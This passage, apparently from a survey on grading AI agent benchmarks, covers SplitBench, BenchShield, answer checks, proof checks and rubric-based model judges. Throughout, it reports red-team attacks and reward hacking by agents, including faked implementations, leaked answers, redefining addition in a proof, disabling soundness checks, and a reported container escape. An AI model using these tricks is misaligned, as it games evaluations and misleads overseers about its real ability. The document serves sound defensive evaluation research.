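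In a separate, more informative experiment, Opus 5.5 attacked each of the 180 converted tasks twice, once with a general description of SplitBench and once with the task's full grading code. It never had the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, and the table shows how the rest ended.

| Outcome | General description only | Full grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
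| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 | 0 |

Weak tests, which SplitBench inherits from the benchmarks, account for 47 of the 64 passes, spread over 34 tasks. One task was to write code to convert a geographic index into data that a program could store and reload. The tests encoded and decoded the index within a single running program, so the attacker's "encoding" could pass by merely pointing to the original object in memory.

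The three faked implementations show a limit of comparing values. The first was supposed to make a library reject web headers that contained line breaks. It left the library unrepaired and took over the adapter instead, reporting that the library had rejected any input with a line break. The second passed the tests' calculations to another library that could already do them. The third wrote the whole observation itself, without letting the tests run, because the expected outcomes could be worked out from the task and the grading code. Hiding the answers gives less protection when each answer is a simple acceptance or rejection that the submission can predict.

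The reviewing agent had missed both mistakes in the conversions. One conversion didn't check the server it was supposed to grade, and another revealed a chess move in a comment in the grading code. Houlamy and colleagues suggest that a person should review each conversion if a benchmark adopts SplitBench without a similar attack campaign.

The 75% rejection rate is not directly comparable to Zeng and colleagues' 63.1% success rate for attackers, because the studies used different attacking models and tasks. Zeng and colleagues also gave the attacker the verifier's code, which may contain expected answers that SplitBench withholds.

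Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, ran the attacks and reviewed the reasons for each pass. The same model wrote the conversions and attacked them, with one attempt per task at each level of knowledge. The instructions also forbade it from breaking out of its container or attacking SplitBench's network components. They found no flaw under these conditions, which is encouraging, but an independent team with more attempts might find one.

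### Tasks that SplitBench cannot grade

Of the 22 tasks that did not convert, 14 conflicted with the design.

| What the task requires | Tasks excluded |
|---|---|
| Special privileges or changes to system folders | 5 |
| A speed target | 4 |
| A running service or process as the result | 3 |
| Results outside any folder SplitBench can capture | 2 |

The other eight were too large for the set-up, had a reference solution that failed its own tests, or triggered the converting model's safeguards.

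SplitBench captures files, so a running web server disappears when the agent's environment stops. It also has no trustworthy way to time a submission. Zeng and colleagues moved KernelBench's timer into a separate process, and this stopped nearly all the unaided attacks. Attackers who had the verifier's code succeeded on the same benchmark, which suggests that moving the timer is not enough.

### When isolation is not enough

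BenchShield looks for exposed paths to the score and checks whether an agent used them. Zheng and colleagues divide the integrity of an evaluation into seven conditions:

- Protected information stays hidden from the agent.
- The agent cannot control the grading.
- Only declared files reach the grader.
- The score comes from a trusted source.
- Errors count as failures.
- Nothing leaks from one run to the next.
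- A passing result means what the task intended.

They examined six standard isolation mechanisms individually. A separate verifier environment removed most of the exposure under the first four conditions. None of the six helped with how the grader treats errors, which depends on its scoring rules, or with what a pass means.

BenchShield first searches a task for possible routes to a false score. During the run it records events such as file transfers and the source of the score, and language models interpret the evidence that fixed rules cannot settle. It labels tasks that have a possible exploit separately from runs that used one, so an honest run on a flawed task does not count as cheating. On its developers' collection of labelled runs, BenchShield was 96% accurate at detecting reward hacking, against 36% for a detector given only the agent's transcript. It could help with cases that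 SplitBench accepts, including copied answers, but it still relies partly on a model to interpret what an action meant.

All the container-based defences also assume that code cannot escape the container. Houlamy and colleagues recount that, in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of its host machine. On a vulnerable machine, the same exploit would defeat every boundary SplitBench sets up.

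Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that an environment for testing hacking skills has to be harder to break than the target inside it. They propose planting *canaries*, random values in places that an honest agent has no reason to read, and voiding the score of any agent that reproduces one. They also suggest paying for attacks on the environment up to a fixed budget, such as $10,000. If the attacks fail and the tasks cost less than that to solve, they would treat the environment as secure for practical purposes. They acknowledge that this is no guarantee, and an environment that passes will need testing again when stronger models arrive.

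## Checking answers and files instead of running programs

A grader can avoid running submitted code if the task requires something it can check by reading, such as a number, a table of predictions or a proof. The checks in this section are *deterministic*, meaning they apply fixed rules, so the same input always gets the same result.

| Method | What the agent hands in | Comparison rule | Best use | Typical failure |
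|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | A number, a word or a secret string | It equals the stored answer | Questions with one short answer | The answer leaks, or the match is too loose |
| File of results | Predictions, recovered data, a schedule | It scores well against hidden values, or has the required properties | Data analysis and machine learning | Public data reveals the hidden values, or the check covers only part of the file |
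| Function call | A function's name and its inputs | It has the same structure as the expected call | Short calls to known functions | The check rejects a different call that does the same job |
| Similarity to a reference | A patch | It repeats enough of the reference patch | Spotting copied work | The check rejects correct work that looks different |
| Machine-checked proof | A proof in a formal language | Every step follows the rules of logic | Properties that someone can state exactly | The theorem states the wrong property, or the file tampers with the checker |

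### Reading a file without executing it

SplitBench, the framework that keeps expected answers outside the test container, uses a *passive check* when reading the submitted files is enough to grade the task. Houlamy and colleagues illustrate it with the Terminal-Bench task `chess-best-move`. The agent gets a picture of a chessboard and must write the winning moves to a file. It may write programs to recognise the pieces and search for moves, but the grader never runs them.

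After the agent stops, SplitBench captures the file and reads it only up to a size limit, since a huge file could use up the grader's memory. It extracts the moves, and the trusted grader compares them with the expected ones. A planted `conftest.py` has no effect because there is no test run to alter, and a program that the agent replaced on its own machine has no effect because SplitBench takes only the file.

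The check still depends on keeping the answer secret. The agent that converted this task for SplitBench left the expected move in a comment in the grading code, and an attacker with access to that code copied it. The file then contained the right move, so it passed.

### Matching a fixed answer

In another Terminal-Bench task, `count-dataset-tokens`, the agent has to count the tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) in a dataset and write the total to a file. The test checks only that the expected number appears somewhere in the file. Houlamy and colleagues' attacker passed with a file that contained every number below ten million. A grader that required the file to contain a single number would have rejected it.

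WebArena had the same weakness on a larger scale. On many tasks, the agent finishes by giving a short answer, and the grader checks whether the expected words appear in it. Wang and colleagues show that one fixed reply could pass many of these tasks by listing the numbers from 0 to 999, followed by "yes", "no", "true", "false" and "n/a".

BenchJack's full exploit of WebArena read the expected result from a local file that the agent's browser could open, then did whatever the task's check required.

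| What WebArena checks | How the exploit passed |
|---|---|
| The text of the final answer | It gave the stored answer |
| The address of the final page | It opened the stored address |
| The content of a page | It used a stand-in website that repeated the required content |

Fixing these two weaknesses requires both exact matching, which would stop the long list, and hiding the file, which would stop an agent from reading the answer there. For NetArena's largest set of tasks, the developers had published all 5,000 questions with their answers in the benchmark's public code repository, so an agent could look up the answers without access to the grader.

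Security exercises often use a *flag*, a secret string placed behind a vulnerability. If the flag is long and random, an agent is very unlikely to guess it, so having it is good evidence that the agent exploited the vulnerability. On Cybench, the models that CAISI checked never guessed a flag, but two of them found solutions online. Generating a new random flag for each run would make published flags useless, but an agent could still follow a published walkthrough to break in.

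Strict matching can also reject a right answer because of its format. If the stored answer is 1000, a plain text comparison marks "1,000" wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore advise benchmark designers to decide in advance how to treat commas, currency symbols and units, and to test the rule on answers that should not match. AgentBench's rules for database answers were too lenient about repeated rows. When an answer had several rows, the grader could compare them as a set, which ignores repeats, so 5, 5, 7 would have matched 5, 7. The repaired version counts the repeats.

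The same checklist includes a simple test for any grader using an agent that gives only empty responses. If the agent scores above zero on a task, the scoring logic has a gap.

### Scoring a file of results

Many tasks have results too large for a one-line answer. In MLE-bench, an agent trains a machine-learning model and submits a file of predictions. The grader scores the predictions against hidden answers, then compares the score with those that earned medals in the original Kaggle competition. It never runs the agent's model or relies on any accuracy figure from the agent.

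BenchJack defeated this check by recreating the benchmark's fixed split of public Kaggle data and submitting the true answers, without changing the calculation. Wang and colleagues also found a slower method. The agent's container had a checking service with no query limit and a leaderboard showing the score needed for gold, so an agent could keep querying the service until its file reached that score.

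A coding agent then repaired the benchmark. It removed the hidden answers from the agent's container and limited the service to 100 queries about the file's format. The benchmark also used a new secret seed each time it prepared the data, so nobody could reproduce the split.

BenchJack exploited 74 of the 75 competitions, the same number as before. Where test rows had kept their original Kaggle identifiers, such as passenger numbers, the exploit used them to look up each row in the public data and copy its answer. Otherwise, it matched rows by their other columns. Some competitions had no new split, and their answers were in the downloaded files. Closing this leak would require test data that nobody can match to a public source, which is hard to obtain for a benchmark built from public competitions.

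In the one competition that BenchJack missed, its perfect predictions scored 1.0, which was also the threshold for gold. The repair had changed the rule to require a score above the threshold, so the exploit got silver. An honest agent with perfect predictions would have missed gold too.

The repair also stopped the grader from hiding most scoring errors. Hiding them had let a file that crashed the scoring formula avoid a failing result.

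Other graders inspect only a few properties of a results file. Houlamy and colleagues' attacker exploited several of these in Terminal-Bench.

| Task | What the test checked | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| Recover a neural network's weights by querying it | A condition on the recovered rows, which an empty row satisfies | Saved one empty row and sent no queries |
| Schedule a meeting | Whether a valid start time appears in the calendar file | Added a decoy line with a valid time, and scheduled a meeting that clashed with another |
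| Merge records from several sources | Two users' values, the row count, the user IDs and one conflict | Wrote files with those values by hand |
| Repair a git repository | The contents of two files | Copied both files from a folder left in the container |

The scheduling test could be much stronger without running anything the agent wrote. The grader could read the calendar, find the scheduled meeting and compare its time with every other appointment. The git task is harder to fix this way because the two files can be correct even if the agent merged nothing, so the grader would also have to inspect the repository's history.

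### Comparing the structure of a function call

Agents often act by calling functions, for instance to search a database or send a message. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that can check such a call without running the function. The grader converts the call into an *abstract syntax tree* (AST), which separates the function's name from its inputs. According to *APIGen* (2024), a paper on training models to call functions, the grader checks that the name is right and that the required inputs are present and have the right types. Because the evaluator doesn't need a working copy of each function, the method can cover thousands of them.

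BFCL also has an executable grader, which runs the model's function call and checks the result. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the benchmark for the Inspect AI software, gives an example from the executable category. A user has a die that shows a six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has a function that calculates this kind of probability from the number of trials (*n*), successes (*k*) and the chance of success (*p*). The expected call uses *n* = 20, *k* = 5 and *p* = 0.6.

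The table applies both kinds of grading to this call and two invented alternatives.

| Inputs in the call | Result | Structural comparison | Comparison of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 20, k = 5, p = 0.6 | 0.0013 | Pass | Pass |
| n = 20, k = 5, p = 0.4 | 0.075 | Fail | Fail |
| n = 20, k = 15, p = 0.4 | 0.0013 | Fail | Pass |

The last call computes the probability of exactly 15 rolls that are not sixes, which is the same event, so it answers the user's question correctly. A structural grader still rejects it unless the evaluator has listed it as an alternative. This limitation matters little when there is only one sensible call, but it would make the method useless for grading a whole program, which a programmer could write in countless ways.

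Running the call also has drawbacks, even though the function belongs to the evaluator. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), a paper on IBM's model for this kind of task, found BFCL's tests of web services brittle because the services were sometimes unavailable or limited the number of calls. *Notation Matters* (2026), which compared data formats for agents, left out the categories it described as relying on live services, whose responses change over time. It said BFCL's structural grader was the most reproducible of those in the four benchmarks it used.

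A structural grader has to read the call without evaluating it. To fix the `eval` flaw in AgentBench's database grader, the repairing agent replaced `eval` with a parser that accepts only plain values such as numbers, text and lists.

### Similarity to a reference patch

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to grade a patch, including its similarity to the fix that the maintainers accepted. Measuring similarity takes one calculation per patch and needs neither tests nor a working copy of the project. But like early text comparisons such as BLEU, it fails valid solutions that look different from the accepted fix.

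One such measure is *token-trigram recall*, the share of the reference's three-token sequences that also appear in the submission. A token is a name, number or symbol in the code. The invented example below applies this measure to the leap-year function.

| Code | Correct? | Token-trigram recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: `return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)` | Yes | 18 of 18 (100%) |
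| `return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 == 0 or y % 400 == 0)` | No | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| `return calendar.isleap(y)` | Yes | 0 of 18 (0%) |

The second function differs from the reference by one symbol and wrongly rejects 2024. The third calls Python's own leap-year function and shares no sequence with the reference. No pass mark could accept both correct functions and reject the wrong one.

Gerek and colleagues use similarity to help check whether a model had remembered the published fixes, rather than to grade patches. They sort passing patches into those written like the reference and those written differently. Similarity is better suited to this job, since tests can't distinguish a copied fix from an original one. But close resemblance is weak evidence of copying when the fix is short. The reference patches in SWE-bench Verified have a median of seven changed lines, and two programmers could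 easily write the same few lines independently.

Similarity scores can also be easy to satisfy when the submission is an image. Two Terminal-Bench tasks compared the submitted image with a reference using a score that accepted a one-pixel image, and Houlamy and colleagues' attacker exploited this.

### Checking a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. A valid proof covers every input, whereas tests cover only the inputs someone chose. A proof that the leap-year function follows the calendar's rules would guarantee that it handles 1900 correctly, even if nobody had thought to test that year.

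The theorem has to state the right property. Suppose an agent must write a sorting function and prove that its output is always in order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this theorem, because an empty list is never out of order. The theorem must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Someone has to notice the missing condition, just as they would have to notice a missing test.

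An agent may also change what the theorem means. Terminal-Bench's `prove-plus-comm` task asks for a proof that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum. The test checks that the proof file compiles and contains certain pieces of text. Houlamy and colleagues report an attack that redefined the plus sign to make the statement trivial. If a + b meant zero for all numbers, for example, a + b and b + a would always be equal. The file would still contain the required text, but the plus sign would no longer mean addition.

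Another attack on the same task turned off one of the proof assistant's soundness checks, which prevent it from accepting false proofs. The attack on Lean's kernel described earlier worked similarly. Proof files can contain settings, definitions and small programs that help build the proof, and the proof assistant may run these as it reads the file. Grading a proof by compiling its file can therefore involve running code, so the grader needs the same isolation as it would for any other program.

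A safer grader would supply the theorem and all its definitions and take only the proof from the agent. It would then check the finished proof with a separate program whose settings the submission cannot change, and reject any proof that relied on unproved assumptions.

### Turning a programming task into an answer task

The leap-year function can show what an evaluator gains and loses by grading an answer instead of a program. In the original task, the agent submits a function, and the harness calls it with several years. In the new version, the agent finds the sum of all leap years from 1801 to 2100 and writes it to a file. The correct answer is 142,400.

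The agent may still write and run code to find the number. After the agent stops, the grader copies the file out of its environment, checks that the file contains a single whole number and compares that number with the stored answer.

| Attack | Programming task | Answer task |
|---|---|---|
| Forging test results or exiting early | Possible if the grader trusts the test run | Gone, as there is no test run |
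| Returning an object that equals anything | Possible if the test compares it directly | Gone, as the grader reads plain text |
| Finding the solution | Possible | Still possible, and one number is enough |
| Guessing | Difficult with varied tests | Harder for a large number than for yes or no |
| Listing many answers | Not normally useful | Works if the grader only searches for the number |

The attacks in the first two rows disappear only if the comparison takes place somewhere the agent can't access. An agent that could edit the stored answer or the file that records the score could still forge a pass.

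Choosing the question matters as much as choosing the tests did. An agent that wrongly treats every year divisible by four as a leap year gets 146,400 and fails, because it includes 1900 and 2100. If the question had covered 1901 to 2099, the mistake would have gone unnoticed, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is a leap year under both rules.

The evaluator could change the range for each run and calculate the new answer with trusted code. A leaked answer would then be useless in the next run, provided the agent could not learn the new range before that run. But the agent would still see the range before answering, so it could solve that one case without writing a function that handles others.

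The answer also reveals little about the agent's programming. The agent might have written a clear function, used Python's calendar library or done the sum by hand. The grader can't check whether another programmer could maintain the code, how fast it runs or what it does with invalid input. This may not matter in data analysis, where the user wants the figure, but it matters a great deal if the user wants software.

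Some programming tasks have no equivalent task that asks only for an answer. In matplotlib-24362, the user wanted `sharex` and `sharey` to accept 1 and 0. An evaluator could ask which line of code caused the error, and a grader could check the reply without running anything. That would test whether the agent can locate the bug, but not whether it can fix it without breaking the rest of the library.

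## Model judges and rubrics that read the code

A language model can grade a patch like the one for matplotlib-24362 by reading it and deciding whether it does what the issue asks. A model used this way is a *model judge*. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of model judges in software engineering, the earliest from 2023, and 27 of them dealt with generated code.

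Since the patch never runs, it can't fake test results. The verdict depends on how well the judge interprets the code and whether text in the submission can bias the judge.

| What the judge receives | Work needed beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task and patch | None | The judge sees little of the surrounding code |
| Task, patch and reference solution | Someone must already have solved the task | The judge may mark down other correct solutions |
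| Task, patch and rubric | An agent explores the repository and writes the rubric | The rubric may include wrong criteria or omit necessary ones |

### Judging from the task and the patch

The simplest judge reads the issue and the patch and returns a verdict or a number, such as the probability that the patch is correct. This takes one model call and no preparation. But a patch contains only the changed lines and a few lines around them. If the patch renames a function, the judge can't check whether other files still use the old name.

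Judges also make mistakes on short functions where they can see all the code. He and colleagues cite a large study by Crupi and colleagues in which even GPT-4-turbo, a strong model at the time, often misjudged whether code was correct. According to Gerek and colleagues, the strongest judge in that study also changed some correct verdicts when the researchers rewrote the code without altering what it did.

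Several methods are meant to make the judge more careful. ICE-Score gives it a fixed series of steps to follow, CodeJudge gives it a list of common programming errors, and SWE-Judge combines the scores of several judges. Another option is to let the judge run code, though grading becomes executable again if the judge runs the submission. He and colleagues describe an experiment by Findeis and colleagues in which running code raised a judge's agreement with the known answers from below 42% to about 72%.

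### Adding a reference solution

A judge with a reference solution can compare what two pieces of code do, even if they look different. It could recognise that `calendar.isleap(y)` does the same job as the reference leap-year function. The reference may also settle details that the issue left open.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how a reference patch affects a model judge that assesses tasks rather than patches. The judge had to decide whether a task's tests matched its instructions, and the researchers compared its answers with human labels. Adding the reference patch slightly raised the judge's F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, from 78.7 to 81.2. When the judge had to decide whether the instructions were clear, adding the patch slightly lowered its F1 score, from 92.3 to 90.8.

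A reference can also make a judge too narrow. In matplotlib-24362, a judge that treated the maintainers' method as the only right answer would reject Claude 2's patch, which worked differently but passed the tests.

### Rubrics written by an agent

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for marking a submission. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) introduced rubrics that an agent writes after exploring the repository. These rubrics were meant for choosing the best of several patches for the same issue.

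The agent starts with the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It can search the files and run commands, but it has no access to the reference patch, the hidden tests or the git history. It writes criteria under four headings:

- **File change:** the patch edits the right places and little else.
- **Spec alignment:** the patch does what the issue asks.
- **Integrity:** the patch does not weaken tests or make unrelated changes.
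- **Runtime:** the code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion has a weight of 3 (must-have), 2 (important) or 1 (nice to have). A judge then reads the issue, the patch and the rubric, and marks each criterion as satisfied (*s* = 1) or not (*s* = 0). The score is the sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria divided by the sum of all the weights:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

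Here is an invented rubric for matplotlib-24362, with the marks for a faulty patch.

| Criterion | Weight | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 1 and 0 for `sharex` and `sharey` | 3 | Yes |
| Makes 1 share the axes and 0 keep them separate | 3 | No |
| Keeps the text options, such as "row" and "col", working | 2 | Yes |
| Changes only the code that handles these options | 1 | Yes |
| Still rejects unknown text options | 1 | Yes |

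The patch satisfies criteria with a total weight of 7 out of 10, so it scores 0.7. But it only gets the two values past the check that used to reject them, and does nothing useful with them afterwards. It may fail every test of the fix, in which case SWE-bench would count the task as unresolved. A must-have criterion carries more weight than the others, but missing one doesn't make the patch fail.

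### Choosing among sixteen patches

To test the rubrics, Raghavendra and colleagues had two small models each write 16 patches for every SWE-bench Verified task. They used several methods to choose one patch per task, then ran the official tests on the chosen patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, and GPT-5 graded the patches.

| How the patch was chosen | Runs the patches? | Tasks resolved, Qwen3-32B | Tasks resolved, Qwen3-Coder-30B |
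|---|---|---|---|
| At random | No | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other 15 patches | No | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | Yes | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a fix written by an agent, as rated by a judge | No | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge with only the task and patch | No | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic rubric | No | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Official tests (best possible choice) | Yes | 51.4% | 65.6% |

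The rubric did best of the practical methods, closing somewhat more than half the gap between a random choice and the best possible one. It beat the simple judge by about four points, a modest lead given that the 54.2% figure has a margin of about 2.2 points either way. Comparing patches with an agent-written fix did worse than using no reference. That fix might have been wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how a judge would do with a reference that maintainers have accepted.

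The rubric-writing model wrote more precise criteria when it could explore the repository. One criterion named the `KeyboardTransform` class in `transforms.py`, where the version written without access required a change to "the kbd role implementation file" and left the judge to identify the file. Removing access lowered the success rate by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's.

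Success rates depended more on which model wrote the rubric than on which model applied it. Rubrics written by the strongest models led to success rates of about 54% on Qwen3-Coder's patches, compared with 43–45% for those written by weaker models. Changing the judge from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 at high reasoning effort raised the rate only from 52.6% to 55.0%.

Rubrics sometimes gave low scores to patches that passed the tests. In matplotlib-26291, saving a figure with a small inset plot caused a crash because Matplotlib called one of its functions without the drawing object that later code needed. One patch avoided the crash by returning an empty box whenever the object was missing. It passed the official tests but scored low on the rubric.

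Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review the unmet criteria on a sample of 100 tasks to see whether such low marks were useful. It classed 54% as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It attributed the other 46% to faults in the rubric, such as demanding a particular method. GPT-5 had also marked the patches, so this was not an independent check.

### Using the score as a measurement

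Choosing a patch requires only that better patches score higher than worse ones for the same task. Gerek and colleagues wanted to use the score to compare coding agents where tests are missing or hard to run. They work at Faros AI, which sells analytics for software teams, and they mainly envisage using the score to compare agents on a team's own repositories. They have published the rubrics and the judge's verdicts, so others can check the results.

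They changed the instructions so that any correct solution should be able to satisfy the criteria. The judge doesn't see the weights, which might influence its verdicts. The number of criteria to aim for depends on *L*, the number of lines changed by the reference patch:

N = min(60, round(8 + L/12))

A seven-line fix, the median in SWE-bench Verified, gets a target of nine criteria. The agent learns nothing else about the reference patch.

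Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one rubric for each of the 500 tasks, and GPT-5.4 graded 7,291 patches that fifteen systems had submitted to the benchmark's public leaderboard. The systems' official success rates ranged from 25.2% to 79.2%.

The researchers compared scores with test results using *AUROC*, calculated separately for each task. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means every passing patch scored higher than every failing one, and random scores would give 0.5.

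Suppose two passing patches score 0.9 and 0.7, and three failing patches score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The 0.9 patch scores higher than all three failures. The 0.7 patch scores higher than one, ties with one and scores lower than one. Counting each tie as half a win, the passing patches win 4.5 of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The mean across tasks was 0.826, with a 95% interval from 0.805 to 0.847. On 27% of tasks, every passing patch scored higher than every failing one. On 9%, the scores did no better than chance. These results cover only the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches. Gerek and colleagues had refined the rubric-writing instructions using test results from 85 of the 500 tasks. The mean on the other tasks was slightly higher, at 0.838, so this tuning doesn't seem to have inflated the result.

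The integrity criteria contributed least. They gave an AUROC of 0.583 when used alone, compared with 0.760 to 0.773 for each of the other three groups. A patch can leave the tests and the rest of the project untouched without fixing the bug.

### Ranking systems by their failures

Tests give all failing patches the same result, although one may be nearly right and another useless. Gerek and colleagues ranked the fifteen systems by their average rubric score on failing patches only, then compared this ranking with the one by official success rate. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was 0.968. It was 0.914 when they averaged scores over only the 42 tasks that every system had failed.

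One explanation is that better systems get closer to a solution when they fail, and the individual test results partly support this.

| Failing patches | Mean rubric score |
|---|---|
| Passed none of the tests of the fix | 0.474 |
| Passed all the tests of the fix but broke something else | 0.684 |
| Passed some of the tests of the fix | 0.719 |

The share of failures in the last two groups rose from 3.8% for the weakest system to 29.8% for the strongest. But the ranking was just as close among patches that passed none of the tests of the fix, where test results can't show which patch was better. The judge may have preferred the way stronger models write code.

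The same pattern makes the score less useful for the best systems. The average score gap between passing and failing patches was 0.480 for the weakest system and 0.062 for the strongest, which used Claude Opus 4.5. Newer agents may produce failing patches that are even harder to tell from passing ones by reading the code.

### What a high or low score means

Patches that passed the tests scored 0.836 on average and those that failed scored 0.513, but the scores overlapped a lot. 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 7.8% of passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one. The tests may be wrong in some of these cases.

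The maintainers' own patches scored 0.814 on average. Only 11.8% of them satisfied every criterion, and 9.4% scored below 0.5. A patch that scores 0.8 might therefore be a complete solution or fall slightly short of one. Scores also depend on which criteria the agent wrote, so Gerek and colleagues advise comparing raw scores only between patches marked with the same rubric.

The maintainers' patches lost most marks on the criteria about which code to change. Passing patches that resembled the reference scored 0.872 on average, against 0.777 for those written differently, although the rubric should treat all correct solutions equally. Some criteria probably described the maintainers' approach instead of the requirement. The model that wrote the rubrics might also have remembered the fixes, which were public before its training. The scores still separated the differently written passing patches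 from failing ones, with an AUROC of 0.763, so the method doesn't depend entirely on resemblance to the reference.

The median rubric cost $0.25 to write, and marking a patch cost about half a cent. Rubrics for all 500 tasks would cost roughly $140, and marking another system's patches would add about $3. The $0.25 median relies on prompt caching, a discount for text that the model has already processed. Without it, the median would have been about $1.16.

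### Why rubric scores and tests disagree

Gerek and colleagues examined individual disagreements and found three causes, though they did not estimate how common each one is.

**The tests don't match the task.** In django-16667, a date form crashed if the user entered an enormous year. For other invalid dates, Django already had a fallback that returned the text the user had entered. Thirteen of the fifteen systems extended this fallback to enormous years. The maintainers instead returned "0-0-0", and the tests require that exact text, which the issue never mentions. Every submission failed, but nine got a perfect rubric score. The maintainers' patch scored 0.773, because it didn't use the existing fallback. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found similar faults in other tests.

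Tests can also be too weak. In django-14122, a default sort order was affecting how database queries grouped their results. One patch stopped every sort order from affecting the grouping, including those a programmer had explicitly requested. The tests covered only the default, so the patch passed. One rubric criterion covered explicitly requested sort orders, and the judge correctly marked it unmet.

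However, that patch scored 0.083, and most of the lost marks had other causes. Two criteria described the maintainers' method, and the judge denied credit for some behaviour that the patch had preserved. The patch deserved a low score, but 0.083 greatly exaggerated the fault.

**The judge misses a defect that running the code would reveal.** In astropy-8707, a patch made the requested change but also left a stray piece of code in another function. Python couldn't load the file, so the tests couldn't start. The patch still scored 0.943 because the criteria covered the requested behaviour but not whether the file was valid Python.

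The stray code was visible in the patch, so a simple syntax checker would have caught it without running the code. Other failures depend on installed packages, the build process or unusual inputs, and a judge that is given only the issue and the patch can't reliably find them.

**The criteria or the verdicts are wrong.** The task django-10914 was to change the default permissions for uploaded files, and the maintainers' fix altered one line. Twelve systems made the same effective change. Four of them changed nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. Some patches that also added a test file or documentation scored 0.14. The judge gave opposite verdicts on criteria that depended only on the shared line.

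A rubric can also leave out a requirement, and the judge will then ignore any patch's failure to meet it. Reviewing the existing criteria wouldn't reliably reveal the gap. Gerek and colleagues suggest asking experts to list a task's requirements without seeing the rubric.

They claim only that the scores put patches and systems in roughly the same order as the tests do, not that a score of 0.8 means a patch meets 80% of the true requirements or that a high-scoring patch will run. The evidence comes from one benchmark of mostly small Python fixes, with one model writing the rubrics and another applying them. To test how well the scores order failing patches, they propose having people rank several attempts at the same task by how close each is to a finished solution.

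### A rubric judge for web pages

Web pages are hard to grade with tests alone, since a page can work without errors and still look broken. *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge that reads a page's source code, looks at screenshots and fills in a checklist. The Qwen team used it to compare eight models on 671 tasks, with an average of 25.9 checklist items per task. More than a third of the items checked whether the page worked, and the rest covered its content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

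| Judge | Rank correlation with human ranking of the eight models | Agreement with people on individual comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.810 | 40–41% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 34–36% |

Both judges ranked the models in much the same order as people did, but their verdicts matched people's on well under half of the 15,698 individual comparisons. Averaging over hundreds of tasks can give a sensible ranking even if many single verdicts are wrong. The judge whose ranking was closer to people's matched them less often on individual comparisons. With only eight models, moving one or two in the ranking can change the rank correlation noticeably.

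The Qwen team reports that rubrics made the judges agree more closely with people. Its agreement figures for the eight models all come from judges that used the rubric, so they don't show how large the improvement was.

A screenshot shows the page at one moment, so it can't show whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad address. When the team used judges like this to train a model, the model also learned to write longer code, which raised its scores. The team therefore built an interactive judge. One model reads the page and the checklist and plans clicks and key presses, which a program carries out in a real browser. Another model then judges the recording together with the source code.

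This interactive judge checks how the submitted page behaves by running it, so this counts as executable grading even though a model gives the final verdict.

### How accurately judges mark single criteria

Agreement between total scores and test results doesn't show how often a judge is right about individual criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels for 2,458 criteria, 843 from coding tasks and the rest from research reports.

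They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones. A judge that always answered yes would score 50%, even if most of the criteria were satisfied.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, coding | Balanced accuracy, research reports |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.5% | 94.7% |
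| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.0% | 89.8% |

The best judges came close to human accuracy on both kinds of task. The coding criteria covered the agent's whole record of work, including its tool use and whether it followed the project's rules. These records averaged about 49,000 tokens, far longer than a typical SWE-bench patch, so the figures may not apply directly to a judge that reads only patches.

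Peng and colleagues found that judges erred sometimes by accepting partial evidence as enough and sometimes by adding demands that the criterion didn't contain. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini and Claude tended to be too lenient. Only about a fifth of these three models' errors overlapped, which suggests that combining different judges could correct some of them.

A stricter prompt did not help every judge. Telling judges to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2 points, even though Kimi K2.6 is the stronger judge.

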